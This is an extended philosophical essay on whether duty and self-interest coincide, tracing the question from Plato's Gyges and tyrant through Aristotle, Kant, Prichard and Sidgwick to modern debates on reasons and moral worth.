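Socrates completes the argument in Book 9 of *The Republic* by describing the tyrannical man, whose worst appetites rule him. He spends his income, runs into debt, and robs first his parents and then a temple. He always feels poor because every satisfaction brings new desires, and he is full of remorse and fear. He is always a master or a servant, never a friend. Socrates adds that winning power makes the man even worse off, and compares a ruling tyrant to a rich man whom a god carries off, with his family and fifty slaves, to a wilderness where no free neighbours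 can protect him. The rich man would have to flatter his slaves to stay alive, and Socrates thinks a ruling tyrant is always in that position.

This is a convincing portrait of an addict, but Glaucon had asked Socrates to compare a just man with terrible luck and an unjust man with excellent luck, and Socrates instead compares the best-ordered soul with the most chaotic one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who live for money or honour might also do well by the same test. With a careful upbringing and a stable society, they could get what they want year after year without regret or fear. The just person's advantage over them is security, because she wants to do whatever is best in the circumstances and can nearly always do it, while they need their circumstances to stay favorable.

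Socrates has two further arguments, both about pleasure. The first is that lovers of wisdom, honour and money each call their own life the most pleasant, but only the lover of wisdom has tried all three pleasures, so we should trust her verdict. McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, doubts that only she has tried all three, because plumbers and investment bankers also enjoy hard intellectual problems. It is also unclear to McAleer how philosophers came to know the pleasure of being honoured, since Socrates has already conceded that the public despises them.

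The second argument is that most bodily pleasures merely relieve a painful lack, as eating relieves hunger, while learning fills us with something more real. Socrates calculates, presumably as a joke, that the best ruler lives 729 times more pleasantly than the tyrant. As McAleer notes, the argument depends on Plato's Forms, the unchanging objects of philosophical knowledge, being more real than ordinary things. It also implies that solving a calculus problem is more pleasant than sex. Plato replies that sex only seems more pleasant, but readers who don't already believe in the Forms have little reason to agree.

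### How much misfortune matters

In Book 1 of the Republic, Socrates argues that justice is enough for happiness. After Glaucon's challenge, he needs to show only that the just are always happier than the unjust. This weaker claim allows that a just man on the rack may be unhappy, even if his soul is in perfect order, as long as an unjust man whom everyone admires is even less happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that extreme deprivation might eventually leave even a philosopher unable to do what is best.

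Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a flute player's good lies in playing well, and that a human being's good must likewise lie in doing well what is characteristic of humans, which is living by reason. He concluded that happiness is virtuous activity over a complete life, though he thought it also depends partly on luck. Possessing virtue is not enough, since a virtuous person could sleep through his life. Performing the right acts reluctantly is not enough either, because a just person chooses just acts for their own sake and enjoys them.

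But virtuous activity needs resources. Nobody can be generous without something to give, and a person whose children have died has lost something that virtue doesn't replace. Aristotle thought it was nonsense to call a good man happy while he was being tortured. He also gives the example of Priam, the king of Troy, who in old age saw his sons killed and his city fall. In Aristotle's view, a good man in that position would not be happy, but he would not become wretched either, because he would never do anything hateful.

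The Stoics held that virtue is the only good and that health, money and family are "preferred indifferents", things a sensible person pursues but whose loss does not make his life any worse. Cicero explained this in *On Ends* by comparing the wise person to an archer. The archer does everything he can to hit the target, but his real aim is to shoot as well as possible, and a gust of wind can't stop him from doing that. Ancient critics asked why anyone should prefer health if it adds nothing to happiness. The Stoics answered that virtue consists in choosing well among such things, so it requires them as things to choose among. Still, few people who have lost a child will find it easy to believe that the loss did not make their lives worse.

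Let *v* be the harm that a wrong act does to the agent simply because it is wrong, and let *e* be everything else he gains by it. Right action and self-interest coincide in every possible situation only if *v* is greater than *e* for every wrong act anyone could perform. The Stoics guarantee this by holding that nothing else he gains is good for him, so *e* is always zero. Plato and Aristotle have to argue for it. Aristotle thinks that other goods count, so he has to hold that they never outweigh the harm of acting wrongly. He sometimes writes as if they don't. He says that a good man who dies for his friends prefers one year of noble life to many ordinary ones. This gives a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others a self-interested reason that does not depend on guilt or reward. Yet Aristotle also says that a brave man loses more by dying the better his life has been, and he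 offers no proof that the noble deed always outweighs the lost years.

People who agree that acting rightly is in one's interest can still disagree about which action is right. In *On Duties*, Cicero describes a grain dealer who reaches Rhodes during a famine and knows that more ships are close behind. He could sell at a very high price by keeping quiet about them. The Stoic Antipater thought the dealer must tell his customers about the ships, while his teacher, Diogenes of Babylon, thought he need only avoid lying. Both men believed that the right course was the advantageous one.

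### Modern versions

F. H. Bradley revived the ancient view in *Ethical Studies* (1876). He argued that in acting we seek to realise ourselves as a whole, which a series of separate pleasures cannot do. He also thought that a person apart from family, work and country is an abstraction. We therefore realise ourselves largely by carrying out the duties of our place in society, and someone who asks what he would get out of this is imagining a self that doesn't exist. An obvious objection is that a prison camp guard also has a place in society, with its own duties. Bradley admitted that a community may be rotten, and that even a good one can't make duty and personal fulfilment agree in every detail.

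Bradley did not offer self-realisation as an inducement to act well. Hull, in *How Can Morality Be In My Interest?*, quotes him as saying that we "degrade and prostitute virtue" when we recommend it for its pleasures to people who do not love it. Hull thinks Bradley and Kant were right that wanting to do an act doesn't make it right, but he points out that a person may still do a right act because they want to do what is right.

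Hull defines an interest as anything that moves a person to choose one thing over another, and self-interest as the pursuit of one's own interests regardless of other people's. On these definitions, morality excludes self-interest, but a person can still have an interest in being moral. To find out what would attract someone to morality, Hull redesigns Gyges's ring so that its wearer can convince anyone that she has given their interests proper weight. He thinks she would still have reasons to do right. By doing right, she could honestly justify her conduct to everyone it affected, have a basis for cooperating with them, and belong to a community of people who settle their conflicts reasonably.

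He concedes that people often act against these attractions, for example by parking illegally in a disabled bay or cheating on a tax return, and that sociopaths don't feel them. His argument shows that someone can want to be moral for its own sake, but not that her life will go best if she is, which is what self-interest means in the dispute with Glaucon.

In "Moral Beliefs" (1958), Philippa Foot tried to show that people have reason to be virtuous whatever they happen to want. She observed that they have reason to protect their hands and eyes in this way, because almost any life requires them, and that courage and self-control are useful for the same reason. She thought justice must also benefit the person who has it, and that if it doesn't, people who recommend it as a virtue are committing a fraud. She argued that it does, because a man who is just only when somebody is looking has to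 be on his guard all his life with everyone he deals with.

One objection is that a just man may die because he is just. Foot replied that courage can also get people killed, and that we still have good reason to be brave. She added that the man could not have had the benefits of being just while being prepared to make an exception in an emergency, because a man prepared to do that isn't just. This reply has the same weakness as Gauthier's defence of constrained maximisers, because on the day that being just leads to his death, the man would still have been better off not being just.

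Foot gave up the argument in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), where she accepted that a man who cares nothing for justice, and does not need it for his own purposes, may be a villain without being irrational. She suggested that just people are like volunteers who serve because they care about the cause. She changed her mind again in *Natural Goodness* (2001), where she argued that someone who ignores the claims of justice reasons badly whether or not justice serves his interest. She discussed letters that opponents of the Nazis wrote before their execution. These men gave up everything they had hoped for, but Foot thought they could also have said that the happiness they wanted was no longer available to them, because giving in would not have brought it.

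Neera Badhwar attacks the modern separation of morality from self-interest in *Altruism Versus Self-Interest*. Her main counterexamples are people who hid Jews during the Second World War. They plainly acted for the sake of those they hid, but Badhwar argues that they also satisfied a deep interest of their own in living by their values and remaining the people they took themselves to be. If so, the same act can be altruistic and self-interested without either motive being a disguise for the other. But she claims in her subtitle only that the contrast is *sometimes* false. A neighbour who didn't help, and thought no less of himself afterwards, did not have the interest that motivated the rescuers.

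### The contented wrongdoer and the ruined saint

The neighbour's case raises a general problem for eudaimonists. Suppose Gyges commits his crimes, takes the throne, and then rules moderately for forty years, sleeping well and enjoying his meals. Nothing in Plato's description of the frantic tyrant applies to him.

Eudaimonists usually reply that the tyrant is missing something, whether or not he notices. The best candidate for what he is missing is friendship. McAleer gives two reasons why a tyrant can't have friends: he cannot accept anyone as an equal, and he values other people only as means to his own ends. This is persuasive about tyrants who treat everyone alike, but a man can love his wife and a few old comrades while robbing everyone else.

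Hooker (1986) reaches this conclusion in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, by asking which moral motives benefit the people who have them. Most of us need other people's affection, which we are unlikely to keep for long by pretending to care about them. We also get more pleasure from the happiness of people we see every day than from that of strangers. Most people therefore benefit from caring sincerely about a few others. This doesn't show that they benefit from caring about everybody, and Hooker remarks that some of the worst villains are said to be devoted to a few people.

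Such affection may begin selfishly and still be real. Hooker imagines a prisoner serving life with two cellmates who mean nothing to him. He asks the prison psychologists to make him care about them so that his days will be more pleasant, and the psychologists succeed. Twenty years later he could escape, but only by doing his cellmates great harm, and he finds he doesn't want to hurt them. Acting on his concern for them is now not in his interest, even though acquiring it was.

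Hooker finds a similar pattern with honesty and promise-keeping. Since the law and public opinion make most people comply most of the time, they may as well enjoy complying, and a moderate attachment to the rules lets them do so. An attachment strong enough to override every other motive serves them less well, because the extra pleasure is unlikely to make up for the extra sacrifices. Hooker calls this comparison speculative, and nobody has measured it. If he is right, being fairly honest serves a person's interests best, but being fully moral requires honesty even at great personal sacrifice. Punishment and disapproval also enforce whatever code a society accepts, so they make cruelty prudent where that code is cruel.

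A eudaimonist can answer that Hooker has counted the rewards of virtue and left out virtue itself. Hooker anticipates this reply and tests it by comparing two men. One achieves nothing but has deep and lasting friendships. The other spends his entire adult life righting a great wrong, and has no pleasure, comfort, friendship or knowledge. The first man's friendships make us feel less sorry for him, but Hooker thinks the second man's goodness does not. He concludes that moral goodness does not in itself benefit the person who has it.

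The test is less decisive than it looks. Sympathy responds to misfortune, and the reformer's misfortunes are no less bad because he didn't deserve them. A better test would compare him with a man who suffered the same privations while working to preserve the wrong. Most people would much rather have been the reformer, and a eudaimonist can say that this is because his life went better. Hooker could reply that they admire the reformer rather than envy him. Examples alone probably can't settle this. Even if the eudaimonist is right, the reformer's sacrifice was in his interest only if his goodness outweighed everything he lacked. Plato and Aristotle would have to insist that he was still better off than a bystander who had wronged people to stay comfortable, and the Stoics that he had lost nothing worth having.

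### From a well-ordered soul to fair dealing

Plato's version faces an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to David Sachs, who raised it in 1963. Glaucon asked why he should *act* justly towards other people, but Socrates described the benefits of having an orderly soul. A patient swindler who drinks little, keeps his temper and plans years ahead seems to have a fairly orderly soul. To answer the objection, Plato has to show that people with just souls refrain from wronging others and also give them the help that justice requires. Socrates asserts the first, saying that such a person would never embezzle a deposit or betray a friend, but he barely argues for it, and he doesn't address the second.

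A Platonist will say that the swindler's reason doesn't rule, because it serves his love of money. This reply helps only if reason aims at more than its owner's peace of mind. One suggestion is that philosophers who understand goodness want to spread it. But Socrates says eight times that the philosophers in his ideal city must be compelled to govern, which is odd if they want to do good. Another suggestion relies on upbringing. The city's guardians learn to love what is fine and hate what is shameful before they can say why, so anyone whose soul is in order will already be in the habit of treating people fairly.

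The second suggestion is more believable, but the connection then depends on what the city teaches. A city that brought up its children to admire successful raids on its neighbours might produce calm, disciplined raiders. Aristotle avoids this problem by counting fairness to others among the virtues from the start, because he thinks human beings are social by nature. But he then has to explain why people outside the raiders' own city matter to the raiders' happiness.

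### Winning by definition

This view is open to the charge that eudaimonists prove their case by changing the meaning of "interest". If the merchant is told that honesty will bankrupt him but is still in his interest, because being honest is part of his interest, he may feel that the subject has been changed. Similarly, a company that writes a public purpose into its charter still has to meet its payroll. Socrates is open to the same charge in Book 1 of the Republic, when he argues that justice enables the soul to do its work of living well, and that whoever lives well is happy. "Living well" can mean living decently or prospering, and the argument seems to move from the first meaning to the second. H. A. Prichard went further and thought it a mistake to look for any proof that doing one's duty is in one's interest.

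The eudaimonist's best reply is that every account of welfare is open to dispute, including the merchant's. The claim that only pleasure matters isn't true by definition of "interest" either, and many people reject it because of Nozick's experience machine. After Book 1 of the *Republic*, Socrates also tries to argue from things that Glaucon already values. He assumes that a happy life will be pleasant and free of frustration, regret and fear, and tries to show that only a just person can count on living one.

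That argument is fair, but it puts the identity at risk. If these are the signs of a good life, then Gyges has them in his fortieth peaceful year, and his injustice has not harmed him. If he is badly off in spite of them, the eudaimonist needs some other way to show it. She can say that people without a virtue are poor judges of its worth, as someone who has never had a friend may not miss friendship. This may well be true, but only people who already care about acting well can confirm it. Aristotle accepted something like this limit, since he thought lectures on ethics were wasted on anyone who had not been well brought up.

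## The moralist position: duty holds whatever it costs

A moralist can grant that Gyges had forty happy years on the throne and still say that he ought not to have killed the king, because in her view the wrongness of the killing doesn't depend on how it affected Gyges.

Kant gave a more ordinary example in a 1793 essay on theory and practice. A man is holding money that somebody left with him for safekeeping. The owner has died, and his heirs don't know about the money and never will. The man has lost his fortune through no fault of his own, and his wife and children are in need. The heirs are rich, unkind and so wasteful that giving them the money would be like throwing it into the sea. Kant thought even a child of eight or nine would say the man may not keep it.

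He added that the child's answer is easier to reach than a prudent one. If the trustee gives the money back, he may gain a valuable reputation for honesty, or nobody may notice. If he keeps it and spends freely, people will wonder where he got it, but if he spends it slowly, his family will stay poor. An egoist can accept that prudence is difficult and still say that the trustee should keep the money if that would turn out best for him.

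### A command without an "if"

Kant's main argument is that a moral command must apply to people regardless of what they want. He called such a command a categorical imperative. A swindler, for example, can't escape the rule against false promises by explaining that he doesn't care about trust. Many other commands apply only to people who want a certain thing, and Kant called these hypothetical imperatives. "Work and save while you are young" is good advice for someone who wants to be comfortable in old age, but it lapses if he expects an inheritance, doubts that he will live long, or thinks he could manage on very little. Hull quotes Kant's claim that the categorical imperative "is founded on no interest", which Kant thought was why it alone could be unconditional.

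Kant argued that a command that applies to everybody can't be based on happiness, even though everybody wants to be happy, because people don't know what will make them happy. A man who wants riches may bring envy and intrigue on himself, and a man who wants a long life may get a long misery. The desire for happiness can therefore support only advice that usually helps, such as to be thrifty and polite. A duty based on that desire would also be conditional on it, even if everyone had it, so the duty not to make false promises would lapse whenever a false promise made someone happier.

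The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. A moral command applies to a person whatever he happens to want.
2. A command that applies only because obeying it serves some want does not apply to people without that want, or when obeying would not serve it.
3. Therefore no moral command applies only because obeying it serves some want.

The conclusion follows, so an egoist has to reject the first premise. Kant admitted that he had so far only analysed what people mean by duty, and that for all he had shown, duty might be an empty concept. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he treats our awareness of duty as a fact we cannot derive from anything more basic. He imagines a prince who threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an honorable person. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he will admit that he could. Kant concludes that the man knows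 he can refuse because he knows he ought to. An egoist will say that the man believes he ought to refuse only because he had a strict upbringing, and the example does not rule this out.

### Answering the wrong question

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard agreed with Kant that duty is unconditional, and thought that most moral philosophers had wasted their time trying to prove that we have duties. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he describes how people come to want a proof. Someone who has learned to pay his debts and keep his promises notices how much he gives up by doing so, and wonders whether he really has to do these things. According to Prichard, Plato, Butler and Mill all tried to reassure such people by showing that doing right would make them happy.

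Prichard points out that this kind of answer works well for medicine, which we don't want to take until someone tells us that it will cure us. Similarly, if someone convinces us that keeping an agreement that seems to be against our interest will benefit us, we become willing to keep it. But we had asked whether we *ought* to keep it, and Prichard says that the answer, even if it succeeds, "only makes us want to keep" our engagements.

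He also rejected the reply that we ought to pay our debts because paying them does good. He thought that if we ask ourselves whether we feel bound to pay because the money will make our creditor more comfortable, we will immediately say no. We feel bound because we borrowed the money. The deposit would do the trustee's hungry children far more good than it would do the heirs, but the trustee should still return it because it belongs to the heirs.

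Prichard thinks we recognise such duties directly, much as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. We may need to learn some facts first. For example, we may not see why we ought to give someone a present until we remember that he did us a great kindness, but then the duty needs no further explanation. Prichard thinks anyone who still doubts the duty should put himself in the situation, or imagine it vividly, and look again. Similarly, a man who has begun to doubt whether 7 × 4 = 28 should do the sum again, because a general theory of knowledge won't help him.

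Prichard returned to the subject in "Duty and Interest", his 1928 inaugural lecture. Brown (2012), in *Glaucon's Challenge, Rational Egoism and Ordinary Morality*, quotes his claim that even if only advantageous acts could be duties, this "would not enable us to vindicate the truth of our ordinary moral convictions". Hurka's explanation, in *Underivative Duty* (2010), is that if keeping a promise is a duty only because it benefits you, then your real duty is to benefit yourself, and keeping promises is one way of doing it. A proof that bases the duty to keep promises on self-interest therefore replaces that duty instead of supporting it. Hurka thinks a moralist can also make the more modest claim that the proof gives the wrong reason for keeping the promise.

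Egoists often treat pursuing one's own interest as simply rational, so that only morality needs justifying. Prichard denied that there is a separate "ought" of rationality. If he was right, egoism is one more claim about what people ought to do, and we can weigh it against others. Hurka suggests the case of a man who wants above all to be rich, and whose best way of getting rich is to kill his cousin and inherit her money. Most people are much surer that he ought not to kill her than of any general principle about satisfying one's desires. This is probably the moralist's best argument. It won't convince someone who lacks that conviction, but the egoist's principle also rests on a conviction, one that fewer people share.

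Prichard took unconditional duty too far when he claimed that we have a duty to promote other people's pleasure but none to promote our own. A. C. Ewing and Michael Stocker objected to the same view in the work of Prichard's colleague W. D. Ross, because it implies that someone must give up 1,000 units of her own pleasure so that others can have 9. Hurka proposes adding a moral permission to pursue one's own pleasure, which can be weighed against duties to others. Someone could then keep 9 units for herself if giving them up would bring others 10, but not if it would bring them 1,000. A moralist can therefore let people look after themselves most of the time.

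Prichard's objection also applies to eudaimonists, even if, as Hurka thinks, Prichard was wrong to read Aristotle as recommending virtue for its pleasures. On the usual reading of Aristotle, the final reason to relieve a stranger's pain is that it makes the helper's life go better, while Prichard would say it is that the stranger's life goes better. Aristotle even says that a good man may let his friend do a noble deed because it is nobler still to be the cause of it. Hurka imagines two such friends on a riverbank, each insisting that the other should have the honour of saving a drowning man.

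Lebar (2007), in *Prichard vs. Plato*, defends the ancient approach as a search for the best overall fit among our beliefs about duty, self-interest and human life, and finds it far more satisfying than Prichard's advice to give up. A eudaimonist can add that a good man on a riverbank thinks about the drowning man, not about his own nobility. This defends the rescuer's motives well, but it doesn't settle whether his own good life ultimately gives him his reason to jump in.

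### Sidgwick's two rational aims

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, had no doubt that people have duties to others, but he could not dismiss egoism. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he found it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe, so a rational person should aim at everyone's good. But it also seemed undeniable to him that, because people are distinct individuals, a person may reasonably make his own happiness his ultimate aim. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason.

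Sidgwick considered how a utilitarian might argue an egoist out of egoism. If the egoist says that his happiness is good, and not merely good for him, the utilitarian can reply that it cannot be a greater good than other people's equal happiness just because it is his. But if the egoist says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness and that others ought to pursue theirs, Sidgwick thought no argument could prove him wrong.

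The conflict would not matter much in practice if promoting the general happiness always made the agent happiest too. In the book's last chapter, Sidgwick concludes that the ordinary rewards and penalties of life don't ensure this. Many crimes go unpunished because nobody detects them. Public opinion can be mistaken, and sometimes turns against people for doing right. Remorse hurts some wrongdoers badly and others hardly at all.

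Mill had hoped that sympathy would bring duty and interest together. Sidgwick agreed that selfish people usually miss a great deal of happiness, but thought that a few thoroughly selfish people seem happier than most unselfish ones. Sympathy is also strongest towards family and friends, so it can make duty harder when duty requires sacrificing their happiness for the sake of strangers. And a sympathetic person may feel an urge to help that is out of all proportion to any pleasure she will get from it. Sidgwick concluded that even if sympathy someday became strong enough to make everybody put the general good first, this would not show that doing so was in their interest.

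Sidgwick thought this would force us to give up hope of making morality completely rational, but not to abandon morality itself. When duty and self-interest conflicted, reason would support both sides, and people would follow whichever of their other impulses was stronger. The first edition ended by calling the attempt to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct "foredoomed to inevitable failure", a phrase he later removed.

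Sidgwick thought only a moral order of the universe could resolve the conflict between duty and self-interest. A just God might reward and punish people so that doing their duty was always best for them in the end, or an impersonal law might do the same, as in the Buddhist doctrine that right conduct brings its own reward. Sidgwick could not prove either within ethics. But he noted that we accept some unproved assumptions in other fields because the rest of our beliefs depend on them, and he left open whether we could accept a moral order on similar grounds.

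Even a moral order would not make right action and self-interest identical, since they would agree only because somebody or something had arranged the rewards. Prichard could also object again that a trustee who believes he will go to hell for keeping the deposit has a strong motive to return it, but that the threat of hell is not what makes keeping it wrong.

### What Kant hoped for

Kant also believed that virtue and happiness must ultimately coincide, but he did not think duty depended on this. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he criticises the ancient schools for treating the two as one. The Epicureans thought that virtue was knowing how to be happy, while the Stoics thought that happiness was being aware of one's virtue. Kant replied that virtue and happiness are different things, and that a person can have one without the other.

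Kant nevertheless thought that the complete good for human beings is virtue together with the happiness it deserves, and that we have a duty to work towards this. We could not have such a duty if the goal were impossible. Nature does not make people happy in proportion to their virtue, and nobody becomes perfectly virtuous in one lifetime. He concluded that a moral person must believe in God and in life after death. He called these beliefs postulates, meaning that we cannot prove them but have to assume them to act as we should.

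Sidgwick needed a moral order to settle what it is rational to do, but Kant's trustee knows he must return the deposit whether or not God exists. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant describes a righteous atheist, with Spinoza in mind. The man is surrounded by deceit, violence and envy, and sees honest people suffer poverty, disease and early death just as animals do. He has the same duties as anyone else but no reason to expect his efforts to bring about the world he is working for.

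Sidgwick required only enough reward to make duty worth the agent's while, but Kant wanted each person's happiness to match what they deserve. Sidgwick rejected Kant's postulate that God exists because he saw no grounds for believing it, and he said that he could imagine believing something merely for practical purposes only as "a momentary half-wilful irrationality". He seems to be right, because a duty to work for a more just world requires only that the work can do some good, and a person can believe that without believing in God.

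### How often duty and interest conflict

Finlay thinks people face a conflict between duty and self-interest almost all the time, whereas Sidgwick thought they rarely recognise one. Finlay argues that we normally ought to choose what is best. For example, if one medicine is best for a child's pain, you ought to give her that one. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, many people gave a few hundred dollars and felt they had done their part. Selling their houses and donating the proceeds would have been morally better, so Finlay concludes that they morally ought to have done so.

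Most people would say that selling your house to help strangers goes beyond the call of duty. Finlay replies that this confuses what we morally ought to do with what our neighbours can fairly blame us for not doing. Neighbours who have kept their own houses can't fairly blame us for keeping ours. He cites Zell Kravinsky, who gave away millions of dollars and one of his kidneys, as someone who makes others question how much they have done recently.

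Finlay then asks whether people could make duty and self-interest coincide by changing what they enjoy. A fan of the Chicago Cubs, who usually lose, would have more happy seasons if he learned to support the New York Yankees. Perhaps we could learn to love helping strangers more than anything else. Finlay grants that this is conceivable but thinks the training would be long and painful, and that it would take luck for a life devoted entirely to other people's needs to be the best one for the person living it.

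Scheffler's idea of potential congruence is much more hopeful. It holds that social arrangements can reduce the conflict between duty and self-interest. He defends a moderate morality that leaves people considerable freedom to pursue their own lives, and he treats this freedom as part of morality rather than an excuse for ignoring it. Finlay objects that such moderate views give social convention too large a role in deciding what morality requires.

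A survey cannot settle whether a donor who gives $300 has done all she ought to. But even if Finlay is right that she hasn't, Scheffler may be right that social arrangements affect how far duty conflicts with self-interest. Suppose that relieving a famine would cost $10 million. A thousand donors would have to give $10,000 each, whereas a government could raise the same sum by taxing ten million people $1 each. Finlay describes people living under present arrangements, and the conflict he finds would shrink if governments provided more of the aid.

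Finlay says that the extent of the conflict is a question for empirical psychology. His view would gain support if people who made very large sacrifices generally went on to have less rewarding lives, even after years of practice and under many different institutions. Comparing generous people with stingy ones would not be enough, since happy people may be readier to give. Scheffler's view would gain support if the same duty required much less sacrifice after a change in the rules. For example, researchers could compare how employees who report fraud fare before and after a law protects their jobs. Such evidence could also show that some changes make the conflict worse, as when a government starts to punish people for reporting fraud.

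### A duty that leaves someone cold

Suppose the trustee listens to Kant and Prichard and says, "I can see that keeping the money is wrong, but I don't care." A moralist thinks the trustee still has a reason to return it. Many philosophers have found this mysterious, since returning the money would get him nothing he wants.

In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives", Foot compared morality with etiquette. One rule of etiquette is that a guest should answer a formal third-person invitation in the third person. The rule still applies to a guest who thinks etiquette is silly, but nobody supposes that he must therefore have a reason to follow it. Kant was right that moral rules apply to people who don't care about them, but Foot's example shows that this doesn't prove such people have a reason to obey.

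Finlay takes a similar view. People can't escape moral criticism by not caring about morality, but this shows only what others will demand of them. Finlay also doubts that there is a further "ought" that decides between morality and self-interest. He thinks the best a person can do is ask which matters more to them. Hurka, by contrast, thinks morality and self-interest can conflict only if both are claims about what one ought to do, in the same sense of "ought".

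Bernard Williams made the objection more general in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). In his view, a person has a reason to do something only if he could come to want to do it by reasoning soundly from what he already cares about. His reasons can therefore differ from what he wants now. In Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin and is about to mix it with tonic. He has no reason to drink the mixture, because he wouldn't want to if he knew what it was. Sound reasoning can also include imagining things vividly, which may lead a person to care about new things. But if the trustee knew all the facts, imagined everything vividly and still didn't care, Williams would say that he had no reason to return the money, though we could still call him greedy and heartless.

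Prichard's later view is open to this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard*, he at first believed that a sense of duty could move people to act without any desire. By 1928, he had decided that nobody acts without in some way desiring to, so someone with a sense of duty also needs a desire to do what is right. It then seems that someone could know that killing innocent people is wrong and regard this as irrelevant to what they do. Prichard could reply that whether the trustee ought to return the money is a separate question from whether he will. This reply is consistent, but the trustee learns nothing new from it.

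Thomas Nagel had offered the trustee a further argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that desires often result from recognising a reason. A hungry man who finds his refrigerator empty wants to go shopping because he sees that he needs food. Nagel thought that we can also recognise reasons in our future needs, and in other people's needs, without first wanting to serve them. The trustee would be outraged if someone kept his children's money, and would think that person had a reason not to. If so, he must admit that he has the same kind of reason. To deny it, Nagel argued, he would have to stop seeing himself as just one person among others who are equally real.

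A determined egoist can escape Nagel's argument by giving up his outrage. He can hate losing the money and try to get it back while admitting that the thief had no reason to leave it alone. Few people could live like that, so the argument shows how much an egoist has to give up, but it doesn't show that he contradicts himself.

Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, replied to Williams in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986). She accepted that a reason must be able to move a person who is thinking rationally. But people aren't always rational: a depressed patient may want to get well and still not take her medicine, though everyone agrees that she has a reason to take it. The trustee's indifference might likewise be a failure of reason. Williams can rule this out only if he already knows that no sound reasoning leads to a moral conclusion, which is the point in dispute. Korsgaard's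 reply is correct, but Kantians still have to show what reasoning leads to a moral conclusion.

She tried to do so in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argued that people find reasons to act in how they see themselves, for example as parents or citizens, which they can do only if they value themselves as human beings and therefore value other human beings too. An egoist will object to the last step, since he may value his humanity only because it is his own. Hurka objects that starting from the agent's concern for his own identity distorts moral duty in the way Prichard described. The trustee should return the money because it belongs to the heirs, whatever he thinks of himself.

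On Williams's view, the young woman who cares nothing about her old age has no reason to pay into a pension if thinking it through would leave her unmoved. Finlay observes that many people seem to care little about their own long-term interest. An egoist therefore can't use Williams's argument against duty and still insist that everyone has a reason to be prudent.

### The same record for thirty years

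An egoist and a moralist might both work as trustees for thirty years and return every deposit on time. Honesty ordinarily serves the egoist's interests, since the heirs know about the money, the courts will enforce their claim and a good name brings in new clients. He may sincerely advise his apprentices never to touch a client's money, and he may go years without thinking about stealing.

Then the case Kant described arises. The owner of the money has died, the heirs don't know about it, and the trustee's family is hungry. The egoist should keep the money if he is sure that nobody will find out and that his conscience won't trouble him too much. The moralist should return it, though doing so will leave her much worse off and nobody will thank her. Sidgwick would think each was acting on a rational principle. A client choosing between the two trustees couldn't tell them apart by their past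 records, but her choice would matter a great deal to her heirs if she died without telling them about the money.

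## Whether right conduct from self-interest is right only by accident

Many Kantians say that the egoist trustee did right only by accident, even though he returned every deposit for thirty years. Herman (1981), in *On the Value of Acting From the Motive of Duty*, gives the best-known version of their argument, which she draws from Kant's example of the honest shopkeeper. The shopkeeper is honest because honesty currently makes him money. If cheating became more profitable, the same motive would lead him to cheat.

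Suppose a self-interested shopkeeper could gain $10 by overcharging a child, but would lose $200 of business if her parents found out. If they would find out one time in ten, cheating would lose him $20 on average, more than he would gain, so he charges her the fair price. If they get busier and would find out only one time in twenty-five, the average loss falls to $8, and he overcharges her. He wants the same thing in both cases, and his conduct changes only because her parents are busier, which has no bearing on what he owes her.

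A long record of honesty doesn't answer this argument. In a passage quoted in *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good*, Herman grants that selfish motives may produce right acts with "any degree of regularity desired", but she objects that they do so only through a "fortuitous alignment of motives and circumstances".

Herman makes the same complaint about kindness. A kind person who sees someone struggling with a heavy box will want to help, even if the box is full of things stolen from a museum. Someone who also cares whether his act is right has a motive for refusing. When he acts rightly, she says, the rightness of his act is "the nonaccidental effect of the agent's concern".

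But people have also done horrible things because they thought it was their duty. A teacher at Pomona College who discussed the paper with a class concluded that any motive can go wrong, because wanting to do right is different from knowing what is right. *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* similarly objects that if acting from duty always produced right acts, the motive of duty would have to be infallible. One of the Pomona students made the good reply that someone who badly wants to do right will work hard to find out what it is. The motive is still fallible, but it gives a person who has done wrong by mistake a reason to correct it, which the shopkeeper whose fraud is paying well doesn't have.

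### Three accounts of moral worth

Both sides in this debate accept that an act has no moral worth if it is right only by accident. They disagree about which motives make an act's rightness more than accidental. Herman thinks only the motive of duty does, so a right act has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is right.

Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, thinks that wanting to do right is neither enough nor necessary for an act to deserve credit. She imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He very much wants to kill Tamara, but refrains because she is Jewish. Ron wants to do right and succeeds, but he deserves no credit, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why he shouldn't kill her.

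Her other example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing, so he decides he must be a bad boy. On Arpaly's reading, he can't turn Jim in because their time together has led him to see Jim as a person like himself. He acts for the reason that makes his act right, without knowing that it is right. She thinks he deserves credit, and that credit in general depends on acting for the reasons that make an act right. Markovits defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons*.

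Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, replies that Huck does right by accident. She compares him to a dancer whose movements happen to spell out Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore, a code of arm signals that the dancer has never learned. The dancer means to make the movements, but she performs the poem by accident because she has no idea that she is performing it. Huck likewise has no idea that he is doing right. Johnson King adds that helping a person escape is right only in certain circumstances, and would not have been right if Jim had been a serial killer on the run. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, argues that acts like Huck's stop looking accidental once we take account of conditional reasons. For instance, Huck's reason for helping might hold only as long as Jim is no danger to anyone.

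The semaphore example differs from Huck's case because the dancer doesn't care about Gray's *Elegy*, while Huck cares about Jim. Johnson King can allow for this, because she thinks people deserve praise for many things. Huck may deserve praise for caring about his friend without deserving it for doing right.

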